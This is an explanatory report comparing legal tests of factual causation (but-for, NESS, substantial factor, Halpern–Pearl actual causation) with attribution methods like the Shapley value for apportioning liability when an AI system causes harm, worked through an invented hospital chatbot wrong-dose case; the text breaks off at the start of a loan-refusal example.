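# Which test of causation should attribution methods meet when AI systems are held to account?

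## The questions an audit asks after an AI system does harm

An attribution method gives each contributor to a computer system's outcome a number for its part in that outcome. Engineers use such methods to see which inputs drive a model's output. After an AI system has done harm, auditors examining the failure for a regulator, an insurer, the operator or one side of a lawsuit can use the same methods to judge which input, component or company caused it. Courts have their own, much older tests of causation. In simple cases, the methods and the tests usually give the same answer. They disagree most when several causes were at work and each alone would have been enough to cause the harm.

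Such claims have already reached the courts. A lawsuit covered by CBS News in July 2026, in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license and of failing to safeguard people who ask its chatbot about their health. Often more than one company contributed to the system. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes a supply chain in which one firm provides training data, another trains the base model, another adapts it and another deploys it. He counts the difficulty of proving each firm's proportional contribution among the gaps in present law. Google had no direct part in deploying the Character.AI chatbot that a teenager talked to before dying by suicide, but it remained a defendant in the resulting lawsuit because it had allegedly contributed foundational technology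 while knowing the risks.

### The wrong-dose case

All later calculations use the following invented case. A hospital has a chatbot that answers nurses' questions about drugs by looking up documents in a collection and composing an answer from them. Two publishers, A and B, have each supplied a document with the same wrong dose for the same drug. The system also includes a dose checker, a program that blocks any answer with a dose outside the safe range, but the deployer D, the organization that put the chatbot into service, had switched it off. A nurse asks about the drug, and the chatbot draws on both documents and gives the wrong dose. The patient is injured, and the damages are $600,000.

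Either document alone would have led to the same answer. If the checker had been on, the wrong dose would never have reached the nurse, whatever the collection contained. Neither the nurse nor the patient was careless, and the two publishers knew nothing of each other.

The first of three questions an auditor could ask about publisher A is whether its document was a cause of the injury at all. Even this yes-or-no question is hard to answer, because without A's document the patient would have suffered the same injury through B's, and B can say the same about A. Yet if neither had published the wrong dose, the patient would not have been harmed.

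An audit can also ask how large A's share was. The answer is a quantity, and the question makes sense only once the audit has found that A was a cause. Even someone who counts A, B and D all as causes has no reason yet to give them a third each, since D's switch mattered whichever document the chatbot used.

Another question is whether A should answer for what it contributed. Suppose A had taken every precaution one could expect of a publisher, but had copied the figure from an official label that contained a misprint. The chatbot would have behaved the same way, and any measurement of it would have given the same result, but A's position in court would be much better. No experiment on the system can settle whether A should answer for its contribution, because that depends on what A owed to patients and how carefully it acted.

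Hilbert proposes three similar questions about each party involved in making an AI system, which he calls attribution, causation and apportionment. His "attribution" is the question of whether the conduct was the party's own intentional or careless act, which is close to the question of who should answer for the harm. This report uses the word in its machine learning sense, the measurement of contributions.

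### Where causation sits in a negligence claim

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) that deals with careless conduct. The person who sues must prove several things, called the elements of the claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements, duty, breach, injury and causation, and divides causation into actual and "proximate" cause. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists five because it counts the two parts of causation separately.

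| Element | What the injured person must prove | In the wrong-dose case |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed the injured person reasonable care | D to the hospital's patients; arguably A and B to people who depend on their dosing information |
| Breach | The defendant fell short of that care | Switching off the checker; publishing a dose without verifying it |
| Factual cause | The breach in fact brought about the harm | Easy to argue against D, hard against A or B alone |
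| Scope of liability | The harm is of the kind that made the conduct careless | An overdose is the very thing a dose checker guards against |
| Damage | The injured person suffered a loss the law recognizes | $600,000 |

"Scope of liability" is the newer name for proximate cause. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose Restatements summarize American common law, adopted the term in the Third Restatement in 2010. That Restatement also uses the but-for test for factual causation, under which the defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it (Steenson, 2023). Its rule on scope limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful (reproduced in For The Defense's *New Duty and Causation Analysis*, 2010). English law has nearly the same elements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's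 *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, which summarizes how a panel of English lawyers expects the common law to treat harms from AI.

The auditor's yes-or-no question belongs to one row of the table, factual cause. The question of who should answer for the harm falls under duty, breach and scope of liability. The size of each defendant's share isn't in the table, and it comes up only once the claim has succeeded against more than one defendant. An attribution score used before then, as evidence that someone was a cause, gives a percentage where only a yes or no is needed.

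A defendant who breached a duty can still win if the breach was not a factual cause of the harm. CALI's *Negligence*, a torts casebook, reproduces *Garrison v. Deschutes County*, a 2002 decision of the Supreme Court of Oregon. A man emptying his pickup at a waste transfer station fell over the edge of a 14.5-foot retaining wall, and he sued the county partly because it had posted no warning. He and his wife testified that they knew about the drop and had talked about being careful. A sign would have changed nothing, so the missing sign was not a cause. The court compared the accident with what would have happened at the same station with a sign, rather than with a world in which the county had built no station and nobody would have fallen.

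Some claims require a causal link but no proof of carelessness. A person injured by a defective product can recover from the commercial seller without proving negligence, as the Congressional Research Service notes. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the European Union applies this kind of strict liability to AI products released from December 9, 2026. In England, hospitals cannot pass on their duty to treat patients safely. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the English panel's final view that anyone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes in breach of it, even if they were not negligent in allowing its use. If D is the hospital itself, the patient might never have to show that switching off the checker was careless.

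### Who pays when several are liable

Suppose the court finds all three defendants liable, the jury puts 50 percent of the fault on D and 25 percent each on A and B, and B has gone bankrupt.

Under proportionate liability, also known as several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. D pays $300,000, A pays $150,000, and the patient does not recover the remaining $150,000. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the patient the whole sum. The patient can collect the $600,000 from either D or A, and whoever paid may then claim the others' shares from them. A and D therefore bear the loss from B's bankruptcy. Many American rules would divide B's share between them in proportion to their own shares, so D would pay $400,000 and A would pay $200,000.

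Under joint and several liability, the size of a defendant's share of the fault can matter little. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the damages are $100,000, and the victim bears 1 percent of the fault, a rich defendant 1 percent and a poor defendant 98 percent. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant alone because that defendant was found to bear some fault.

In other jurisdictions, joint and several liability depends on whether a defendant's share of fault reaches a threshold, so the size of the share matters a great deal, but only near that threshold. With a threshold of 51 percent, D at 50 percent owes $300,000, and one more point of fault could make D liable for the full $600,000. Pennsylvania's threshold is 60 percent. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury assigned 19 percent to an employee and 45 percent to the employer, and the court added the two, which put the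 employer above the threshold at 64 percent.

Legislators have not settled on one rule for dividing liability when AI causes harm. In certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would authorize joint and several liability along the whole chain of companies behind a system.

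All these percentages of fault combine more than one factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the strength of the causal connection as one factor in dividing liability, alongside the degree of fault. An attribution score therefore measures, at best, one of the factors in a jury's percentage.

### Parties, baselines and the harm table

To compare legal tests with attribution methods, we must apply both to the same facts, stated in the same form. This requires a few definitions.

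A *party* (a "player" in game theory) is any contributor under judgment: a firm, a person, an AI agent, a document or a single input to a model. A court's list of parties is shorter because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. Who is on the list affects everyone's share. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm from generative AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed a comprehension check in both of their cases, 69 put some fault on the AI system. The researchers then told the participants that an AI system could bear no legal fault and had them divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received noticeably more fault than before, although the deployer could have been given the AI's whole share. In the wrong-dose case the parties are A, B and D. The chatbot, the nurse and the maker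 of the underlying language model are fixed background, a framing choice that a defendant might well contest.

A *baseline* is what we imagine in place of a contribution. In *Garrison* it was a station with a warning sign. Here, D's baseline is a working dose checker. For each of the publishers, A and B, the baseline is the collection without that publisher's document. It could instead be the collection with a corrected version of the document, and using a different baseline can change who counts as a cause.

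The *harm table* lists, for every set S of parties, whether harm occurs when the parties in S contribute as they did and all others are at their baselines. The entry for S, v(S), is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. In this case, v(S) = 1 exactly when S contains D and at least one of A and B.

| Parties who contribute (S) | Dose checker | Wrong dose in the collection | v(S) | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
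| nobody | on | no | 0 | $0 |
| A | on | yes | 0 | $0 |
| B | on | yes | 0 | $0 |
| D | off | no | 0 | $0 |
| A, B | on | yes, twice | 0 | $0 |
| A, D | off | yes | 1 | $600,000 |
| B, D | off | yes | 1 | $600,000 |
| A, B, D | off | yes, twice | 1 | $600,000 |

Only the bottom row describes what happened. The other seven are claims about what would have happened, and an auditor with access to the chatbot can check them by running it again with a document removed or the checker on. Courts can rarely rerun human conduct this way. But this advantage shrinks quickly, because each additional party doubles the number of rows, and twenty documents would need more than a million. A chatbot may also give different answers to the same question on different runs, in which case v(S) becomes a probability of harm or an average loss.

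The rows for A and B show *overdetermination*, in which several causes operate together and fewer of them would have been enough. Removing either A or B from the bottom row leaves the harm in place, but removing both prevents it. The standard legal example is two fires that join and burn down a house, when either would have burned it down alone. In *preemption*, one fire destroys the house before the other reaches it. The chatbot case would be preemption if the chatbot stopped at the first document with a dose in it and happened to open A's, so that B's document never entered the answer. All eight rows of the harm table would still be the same.

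### From three numbers to a verdict

Given this table, an attribution method returns three numbers, one for each party. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) gives a practical example of such output. It traces the losses of AI agents in finance to the agents' decisions and to faults in the infrastructure around them. It divides the infrastructure's effect among individual messages using the Shapley value, an averaging rule from game theory whose shares add up to the whole. When either of two faults would have been sufficient alone, the rule splits the credit evenly between them.

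A court must first decide whether each defendant was a factual cause of the harm, so it can't begin with an even split, though that may be a sensible bookkeeping rule. It might want a percentage only for a defendant that was a factual cause, and only after the other elements of liability are established. An attribution score also doesn't determine the cutoff for factual cause. If one method gives A a score of zero and another gives A a small positive score, that small difference could decide whether A owes nothing or $600,000 under joint and several liability.

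Asking people what caused a harm does not settle which notion of cause an audit should use. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described to one group of participants a user who orders an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it does. On a scale from 0 to 100, the participants rated the user's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62.2. The researchers also asked how likely the loss would have been without the user, or without the AI, and the answers for the two did not differ significantly. The participants therefore meant more by "cause" than how much the outcome depended on each contribution. An attribution method's calculations also rely on some meaning of "cause", so auditors who present numbers to a court have to decide which meaning those numbers should reflect.

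## But-for causation and the legal tests for several sufficient causes

Under the but-for test, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct." This wording comes from section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, drafted in 2002. A but-for cause is a necessary condition for the harm, given the other circumstances.

A harm can have many but-for causes, so pointing to others does not help a defendant. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court illustrated but-for causation with a baseball game. If the visiting team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1 to 0, the victory resulted from both the home run and good pitching. If the team wins 5 to 2, the same home run made no difference to who won, and it would be odd to say that the victory resulted from it.

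In the harm table, the but-for test compares the row that describes what happened with the row in which only one party is at its baseline. If N is the set of all parties, party i is a but-for cause when v(N) = 1 and v(N without i) = 0. In the wrong-dose case, D passes this test. A and B fail it because each one's document duplicates the other's. A court that applied only this test would leave D liable for the whole $600,000, with no claim against either publisher.

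When no party is in D's position, the but-for test can clear everyone. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) reproduces the Restatement's version of the two merging fires. Rosaria and Vincenzo, camping separately in a dry forest, each fail to put out a campfire, and the fires together destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither is a but-for cause. Rosaria would have had to pay for the lodge if Vincenzo had put his fire out, so the owner loses that claim only because Vincenzo was careless too.

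One way to save the test is to describe the harm in more detail. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American criminal law, does this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Johnson (2016), in *Cause-in-Fact After Burrage v. United States*, discusses a man who dies from two simultaneous shots, each fatal. If the result is "death from two bullet wounds" rather than "death", it would not have happened without both shots. The patient's injury could likewise be described as an injury from an answer based on two documents, which would make A and B but-for causes. But with enough detail, anything that made even a slight difference to the harm becomes a cause. If a typing error in the nurse's question changed a comma in the chatbot's answer, the error was necessary for an injury from exactly that answer.

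### Section 27 of the Restatement

The American Law Institute kept the but-for test and added an exception in section 27. Under the section, as quoted in Kohn's *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, if several acts occur and each alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. The rule follows *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, a 1920 Minnesota decision in which sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin. The court held the railway responsible, although the other fire would have burned the plaintiff's property anyway.

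Kohn notes that few modern cases apply *Anderson*, perhaps because investigators rarely find two truly simultaneous causes. When a chatbot reads several documents before writing one answer, two of them can easily be simultaneous causes of that answer.

Section 27 makes both publishers factual causes in the wrong-dose case, as long as "alone" means "without the other publisher". Without B's document, A's would be a but-for cause, because removing it too would prevent the injury. The same reasoning applies to B. If "alone" meant "without any other wrongful act", A would not qualify, since A's document was harmless while the checker was on.

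Comment f to section 27 deals with this difficulty by extending the rule from single acts to sets of acts. In its main illustration, Able, Baker and Charlie, acting independently, each carelessly lean on Paul's car, which is parked at the top of a mountain. The car rolls over a low curb and falls. One person's push would not have moved it past the curb, but any two pushes would have. No single push was necessary or sufficient, yet under comment f all three people are factual causes. Another illustration, which Ferey and Dehez discuss, shows that several sufficient sets can share an element and still be causes. In the wrong-dose case, the sufficient sets are A with D and B with D, which share D.

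Comment g applies the rule to disease. Suppose a toxic substance causes cancer above a certain dose, and several companies together exposed a worker to more than that dose. Each exposure before the worker contracted the disease is a factual cause, even if the worker would have fallen ill without it. The nearest parallel in AI is a model that learns a false claim after enough repetitions in its training data, when several suppliers' data together repeated the claim more often than needed.

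Section 27 is less settled when one of the sufficient causes is innocent. Suppose A was careless, but B took every reasonable care and copied the wrong dose from a misprinted official label. A can argue that the patient would have suffered the same injury even if A had done its job. Under *Anderson*, that argument does not defeat causation, and Sebok, in *Damages*, reads section 27 the same way: the wrong is complete whether the other cause was wrongful or innocent. He adds that the section leaves the amount of damages open. A later draft Restatement on remedies discusses that question but leaves it unanswered for an innocent second cause, because two principles conflict. A wrongdoer should repair what follows from the wrong, but nobody should have to repair a loss that would have happened innocently anyway.

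Kohn gives the example of a nursing home resident who catches COVID-19. Staff whom the home had carelessly left without protective equipment exposed her to the virus, and so did a fellow resident with a brain injury who could not understand the risk. If an innocent sufficient cause barred recovery, the home could avoid liability by pointing to the other resident. An AI company could likewise avoid liability for a careless mistake in its data whenever an honest mistake elsewhere in the data duplicated it.

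### The NESS test

Section 27 modifies the but-for test for particular causal patterns. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed one test for all of them, building on work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of actual conditions. The set must be enough to bring about the harm, but would not be enough without that condition. The set itself need not be necessary for the harm, because another sufficient set may also have been present.

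For Paul's car, the test for Able runs as follows:

1. List the conditions that were actually present: the three pushes, the slope, the low curb and so on.
2. Choose a set of them that is enough to send the car over the curb. Able's and Baker's pushes, with the slope and the curb, will do.
3. Take Able's push out of that set. Baker's push alone does not move the car far enough, so Able's push was necessary to the set, and it is a cause.

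Baker passes the test with the same set, and Charlie passes with a set that pairs him with either of the others. Leaving Charlie out in step 2 is essential because no single push is necessary in the set of all three. The but-for test fails for the same reason.

The same steps apply to the wrong-dose case. The set of A and D, with the nurse's question and the chatbot in the background, is enough for the injury. Without A, D's switch has no effect because there is no wrong dose to block. Without D, the checker stops A's dose. Both are therefore causes, and the same reasoning applied to the set of B and D makes B a cause as well. In the notation of the harm table, party i is a NESS cause when some set S containing i has v(S) = 1 and v(S without i) = 0. The but-for test is the special case in which S must be the full set N.

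Ferey and Dehez collect further cases. In one, a bridge that collapses when its load reaches 16 units is carrying a train weighing 10, and three people have left weights of 6, 3 and 3 units on it. In another, a pond becomes lethal to salmon above 75 units of a chemical, and three firms have poured in 50, 30 and 30.

| Case | But-for causes | Smallest sufficient sets | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|---|
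| Two fires | none | each fire | both fires |
| Paul's car | none | any two pushes | all three pushes |
| Bridge | none | the 6; the two 3s together | all three weights |
| Salmon pond | the 50 | the 50 with either 30 | all three firms |
| Wrong dose | D | D with A; D with B | A, B and D |

The pond and wrong-dose cases have the same structure, with one necessary party and two interchangeable ones. Under the NESS test, all three are causes. As Ferey and Dehez point out, the test reveals little about how much each contributed, though most people would say that the firm with 50 units contributed more. The test is also broad. The nurse's question was a necessary element of the same sufficient sets, so it is a cause too, and it drops out of the lawsuit only because asking it was not careless.

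Failed safeguards are a harder case for the NESS test. Suppose D switched off the dose checker, but its maker had also forgotten to enter this drug in its database, so the checker would have let the dose through even when switched on. Either failure was enough to let the wrong dose reach the nurse, so the NESS test, as worded, counts both as causes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts mostly find no liability when several failures to act would each have been enough for the harm, even if every failure breached a duty. The same holds when people disable safeguards and each act of disabling would have been enough. A deployer that skipped a safety check therefore has good reason to show that the check would have failed anyway.

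### The "substantial factor" test and *Doull v. Foster*

Before section 27, American courts often handled the two-fires case with the looser phrase "substantial factor". The first two Restatements allowed a jury to find that a defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm when two forces were at work and each was sufficient to cause it. Courts came to use the phrase in cases with several possible causes of any kind, and in *Doull v. Foster* (2021) the highest court of Massachusetts abandoned it.

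Laura Doull saw a nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, three times for shortness of breath, which Foster attributed to asthma and allergies. Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and she later died of a heart and lung disease they led to. The jury found that Foster was negligent in missing the clots but that her negligence did not cause the death. A defense expert had testified that the disease was already too advanced for an earlier diagnosis to have changed the outcome. Doull's family appealed, arguing that the judge should have asked the jury whether the negligence was a substantial contributing factor in the death instead of whether it was a but-for cause.

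The court rejected the appeal and found that the word "substantial" misleads juries. It can be too strict, because a jury may reject a necessary condition that looks minor. It can also be too lenient, because a jury that sees serious negligence may call it substantial without deciding whether it changed the outcome. Deciding what is substantial also involves policy judgments that belong under scope of liability. The court said that most cases with several alleged causes don't need an exception to the but-for test. The test had worked in Doull's case, where it separated careless conduct from conduct that made a difference.

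In cases like the two fires, Massachusetts judges should now tell the jury the story of Rosaria and Vincenzo, then explain that causation is satisfied when competing causes operate at the time of the harm, "each of which is sufficient without the other". This covers A and B if the jury takes the disabled checker as given, but not Paul's car, where no push was sufficient without another. A footnote in *Doull* describes the Restatement's causal sets as an optional aid that leaves the but-for standard unchanged, so a plaintiff suing three careless pushers could have trouble in Massachusetts. The court also kept the old test for cases involving asbestos and other toxic substances, where it is often impossible to prove which exposures were necessary.

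A concurring opinion in the case defended the substantial factor test. It argued that jurors should start with what happened and ask what part the defendant played, because "what if" questions lead them to speculate, which defendants can exploit by blaming someone who is not on trial. The majority replied that the success of the old practice was the concurrence's own assessment, and that the experienced trial judge had himself remarked on the confusion in the law. Speculation is less of a concern for a chatbot, because an auditor can rerun the system without a document. It is still a concern for the people involved, such as a nurse who might have noticed a slightly different answer.

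### European principles and English insurance law

The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a set of model rules published in 2005, deal with these cases in two articles, both quoted by Ferey and Dehez. Under Article 3:102, if each of several activities alone would have caused the damage at the same time, each counts as a cause. This rule applies to the two fires and, when the checker is off, to A and B.

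Article 3:105 covers the opposite situation, in which it is certain that no activity caused the whole damage or any definite part of it. The article presumes that those likely to have contributed caused equal shares. Able, Baker and Charlie would each be liable for a third of the damage to the car. This is simple, but in the salmon pond the firm that poured in 50 units would be presumed to have caused the same third as a firm that poured in 30. The article also combines the question of who is a cause with the question of how to divide the damages, which American law keeps separate.

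The UK Supreme Court went further than either article in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). Businesses had bought insurance against losses from an infectious disease occurring within a certain distance of their premises. When the government imposed restrictions because of COVID-19, the insurers argued that the local cases had not caused them, because the thousands of cases elsewhere in the country would have led to the same restrictions anyway.

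The court rejected this argument. It held that an event can be a cause of a loss that many similar events combined to produce, even if that event was neither necessary nor sufficient for the loss. Each case of illness that had occurred by the date of a government measure was a separate and equally effective cause of that measure. A business had to show only that the government adopted the measure in response to cases of the disease, at least one of which was within the insured area.

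The court's decision rested on what the insurance policies meant, so it does not set a general rule for AI systems with thousands of contributors. Insurers who sold cover for local cases of a disease that spreads widely could not have intended a test that would defeat the cover whenever the disease did spread. A patient has no such contract with the publisher of one document among thousands.

### *Burrage* and *Paroline*

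In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court faced the same kind of problem in two criminal cases. It required but-for causation in the first and departed from it in the second, three months later.

In *Burrage*, Joshua Banka died after a drug binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Banka had also taken oxycodone and other drugs. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death, but neither could say whether he would have lived without it. One said only that his death would have been "very less likely". Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years for a dealer if death "results from" the use of the drug, and the trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough.

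The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that count. It held that "results from," in ordinary language, requires but-for causation, which the prosecution had not proved. The government wanted a test that a drug would meet if it contributed to a combination of drugs that was itself a but-for cause of death. The Court objected that such a test has no clear cutoff, and asked whether it would be enough for a drug to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15, or five. An attribution score offered as proof of causation is open to the same objection, since a score of 0.15 comes with no rule for when 0.15 is enough.

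The Court limited its holding to cases in which the drug was not "an independently sufficient cause" of death, and left open whether the but-for test applies when it was. It described two attackers who act independently at the same moment, one stabbing a man and the other shooting him in the head, each inflicting a fatal wound. Courts generally hold the attacker with the knife liable, although the victim would have died anyway. The Court said it need not accept or reject this special rule, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. If the Court later applied the but-for test to independently sufficient causes, two dealers who each sold the victim a fatal dose would both escape the longer sentence. It is also unclear whether a contribution like A's would count as independently sufficient, since A's document could do no harm until D switched off the checker.

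Johnson disputes the Court's claim in *Burrage* that state courts usually require but-for causation in similar criminal cases. He shows that many state courts hold a defendant responsible for conduct that contributed to a death or hastened it, even by a moment. *Burrage* doesn't bind state courts when they interpret their own states' laws, though several have followed it.

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), Paroline had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, two of which showed a victim known in the case as Amy. Federal law required him to pay restitution for the losses that resulted from his crime, and Amy asked for nearly $3.4 million in lost income and treatment costs. Thousands of people had possessed images of her, and she did not know who Paroline was. No one could show that her losses would have been smaller without him, and his possession of two images was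 not sufficient to cause them all.

The Court discussed Paul's car and comment f, and called tests of this kind "a kind of legal fiction or construct". It said that, strictly speaking, conduct that is neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome has not caused it, which is the reverse of what the UK Supreme Court would say seven years later. But the U.S. Court also held that the law sometimes needs the fiction, because a person harmed by many wrongdoers together should not be worse off than a person harmed by one.

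But the Court refused to treat Paroline as a cause of the entire loss. It told the trial court to set an amount that matched his relative role, more than a token sum but less than the whole loss. Relevant factors included how many offenders had contributed and whether he had distributed the images. According to the American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017), Chief Justice Roberts dissented because he thought Paroline's contribution could not be calculated, and he would have awarded nothing. Justice Sotomayor, also dissenting, would have held him jointly and severally liable for everything. The majority's approach is close to an attribution method because it assigns a share to someone who fails the but-for test, but the Court warned that setting the amount could not be "a precise mathematical inquiry".

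### Objections and alternatives

The law professor David Fischer objects to the NESS test by splitting contributions into parts. In a version of the earlier bridge example, the bridge collapses under 16 units and carries the 10-unit train plus weights of 6 and 3, left by two careless people. With the train on the bridge, the 6 is sufficient for the collapse. The 3 is not, and adding it to any set of whole contributions never changes whether the bridge collapses, so its owner isn't a cause. But if the 6 is treated as two blocks of 3, any two of the three blocks bring the bridge down, as in Paul's car, and the owner of the single block becomes a cause. With finer splitting, the same argument works for a weight of 1 unit or any lighter weight.

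Auditors of an AI system can choose a unit of analysis without noticing. Suppose a chatbot repeats a dose only if at least two passages state it, and the same wrong dose appears in two passages from publisher A and one from publisher B. B is not a cause if the parties are publishers, but all three passages are causes if the parties are passages. Using software that splits documents into passages before scoring them makes passages the parties, even if no one has discussed that choice.

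Comment f mentions this situation, in which a small contribution becomes sufficient only when combined with part of a larger one, but takes no position on it. The courts have not settled it either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two attackers stab a man at the same time, one fatally and one not. Courts always hold the attacker who inflicted the fatal wound liable for the death, but they rule inconsistently on the other.

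Defenders of the NESS test can answer that a trivial contribution may be a cause without creating liability. The Restatement's section 36 excludes trivial contributions at the later stage of scope of liability, and *Doull* endorses leaving the exclusion to that stage. This answer resolves the feather example but not the example of B's passage, which was one of three and hardly trivial.

There is also a good argument for allowing the split. If three people had each left 3 units on the bridge, all three would be causes. The total weight and the collapse are the same when one person owns 6 of those units, so it is hard to see why the person who left the other 3 should then escape responsibility. But the law judges what people did, and the owner of the 6 left one weight, not two. An auditor can at least report both results and say which choice of unit produced each.

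Jane Stapleton, another legal scholar, would widen the definition of a cause. As Ferey and Dehez quote her, a factor should count if the harm would not have occurred without it, or if it made some positive contribution to the mechanism by which the harm came about. All three pushes on Paul's car contributed force, so all three count, and nobody needs to search for sufficient sets. In the wrong-dose case, D meets the first condition, and A and B meet the second because the chatbot drew on both documents.

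The weakness of Stapleton's proposal is the word "contribution". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the notion primitive and mysterious, since courts applying it must rely on their causal intuitions wherever the but-for test gives the wrong answer. Her supporters could reply that mechanisms can often be inspected. That is true of force on a car but only partly true of a language model. A log can show that the chatbot opened both documents, but the dispute is usually about whether each of them influenced the answer.

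A more technical defense of the but-for test comes from statistics. The *potential outcomes* framework lists the outcome under every combination of the possible causes, as the harm table does, and defines an effect as the difference between two entries in the list. On this view, the but-for test seemed to fail in the two-fires case only because courts compared both fires with one, which is uninformative. Comparing both fires with none shows that the harm would not have happened without them.

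This is correct, but the list leaves open which comparison should count in court. A well-known American treatise on torts, quoted in *Burrage*, proposes that when the combined conduct of several people is a but-for cause of the harm, and the but-for test applied to each of them separately would clear them all, each person's conduct is a cause. Taken literally, this rule includes bystanders, because the lodge would also have stood without the combined conduct of Rosaria, Vincenzo and a camper who was asleep in his tent. The rule also fails to cover A and B when D is in the group, because the but-for test does not clear D.

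Counting a party as a cause only if it is a needed member of some group solves both problems. A party is needed if removing the whole group prevents the harm but removing only the other members does not. The sleeping camper is not a cause under this test, since removing the two fires is enough to prevent the harm. A is a cause, since removing A and B together prevents the injury and removing B alone does not.

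With this repair, the test identifies exactly the same causes as the NESS test. If a party is necessary for a set to be sufficient, removing that party and everyone outside the set prevents the harm. Putting only that party back restores the harm, so the party was a needed member of the removed group. The argument also works in reverse, from the group to the set. For A, the sufficient set is A with D, and the matching group is A with B. A lawyer can therefore present the same finding to a jury by saying either that A's document and the disabled checker were together enough to injure the patient, or that the patient would have been safe if neither publisher had supplied the wrong dose.

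## Actual causation, and causes that never got to act

In the preemption version of the wrong-dose case, the chatbot stops at the first document that contains a dose. It copies the wrong dose from A's document and never opens B's, and the patient suffers the same injury.

Most people would say that A's mistake caused the injury and B's did not. Criminal courts make the same distinction. *A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases* (Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York case in which Bush shot and killed Geller, and Dlugash then fired several shots into the body. The court held Dlugash guilty only of attempted murder, although his shots would have killed Geller if Bush had not fired first.

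The harm table cannot show this difference. Its rows stay the same because, without A's document, the chatbot would have gone on to B's. Swapping A's and B's names also leaves every entry unchanged, so any formula that uses only the table, and does not favor a party for its name, must give A and B equal scores. This applies to the Shapley value and every other method that works from complete runs of the system with some parties removed. It also applies to the table-only form of the NESS test, which counts B as a cause because B and D together would have been enough.

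Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, raises the same objection to Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's influential definition of responsibility. Their definition uses game theory and treats the outcome as a direct function of what each person does, so it cannot represent a cause that works through intermediate steps. Beckers allows that a more detailed kind of game might represent those steps.

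### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causation using a *causal model*, which includes the intermediate steps. A causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation for how its value depends on the others. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program, because the right side determines the left and never the reverse. To find what would happen if a variable had a different value, one replaces its equation with that value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

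For the chatbot that stops at the first dose, let A and B equal 1 if the publisher's document is in the collection, and let D equal 1 if the checker is off. The other variables follow from these:

- readA = A. The chatbot opens A's document if it is there.
- readB = 1 if B = 1 and readA = 0. The chatbot opens B's document only if it has not already found a dose in A's.
- dose = 1 if readA = 1 or readB = 1. The answer contains the wrong dose.
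- harm = 1 if dose = 1 and D = 1.

Halpern has revised the definition of an actual cause since he and Pearl first published it. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, state the modified version in three clauses. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets all of them:

1. *Factivity.* The facts and the outcome really occurred.
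2. *Witnessed necessity.* There are some other facts, called witnesses, such that the outcome disappears when one changes the candidate cause and holds the witnesses at their actual values.
3. *Minimality.* No smaller part of the set meets the first two clauses.

A's document was in the collection and the patient was injured, so A meets the first clause. For the second, the witness is the fact that the chatbot did not read B's document (readB = 0). If we hold that fact fixed and remove A's document, the chatbot has no dose to copy and the injury does not occur. A is a single fact with no smaller part to test, so it is an actual cause. D is also an actual cause, and it needs no witness because switching on the checker prevents the injury by itself.

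B fails the second clause because, whichever other facts we hold at their actual values, removing B's document leaves A's in place, and the chatbot reads it. Removing both documents would prevent the injury, but the pair fails the minimality clause because A meets the first two clauses on its own. B is therefore not part of a cause.

Holding a witness fixed shuts off a backup route that was never used, to check whether the outcome depended on the route that was. The test for A therefore describes a chatbot that finds nothing from A and still refuses to open B's document, although the real chatbot would have opened it. One may object that such a chatbot is impossible, but the but-for test already covers what would really have happened, and it didn't separate A from B. Following the wrong dose forward through the equations leads to the same verdict, because the dose went from A's document into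 the answer and nothing from B's document was used.

### A loan refused without a credit check

Urbaniak and colleagues' main example is an imaginary bank that checks credit only for men and rejects all other applicants. Alice, who has bad credit, applies, and the bank refuses her. It never looked at her credit, so the natural explanation is that it refused her because she is a woman.

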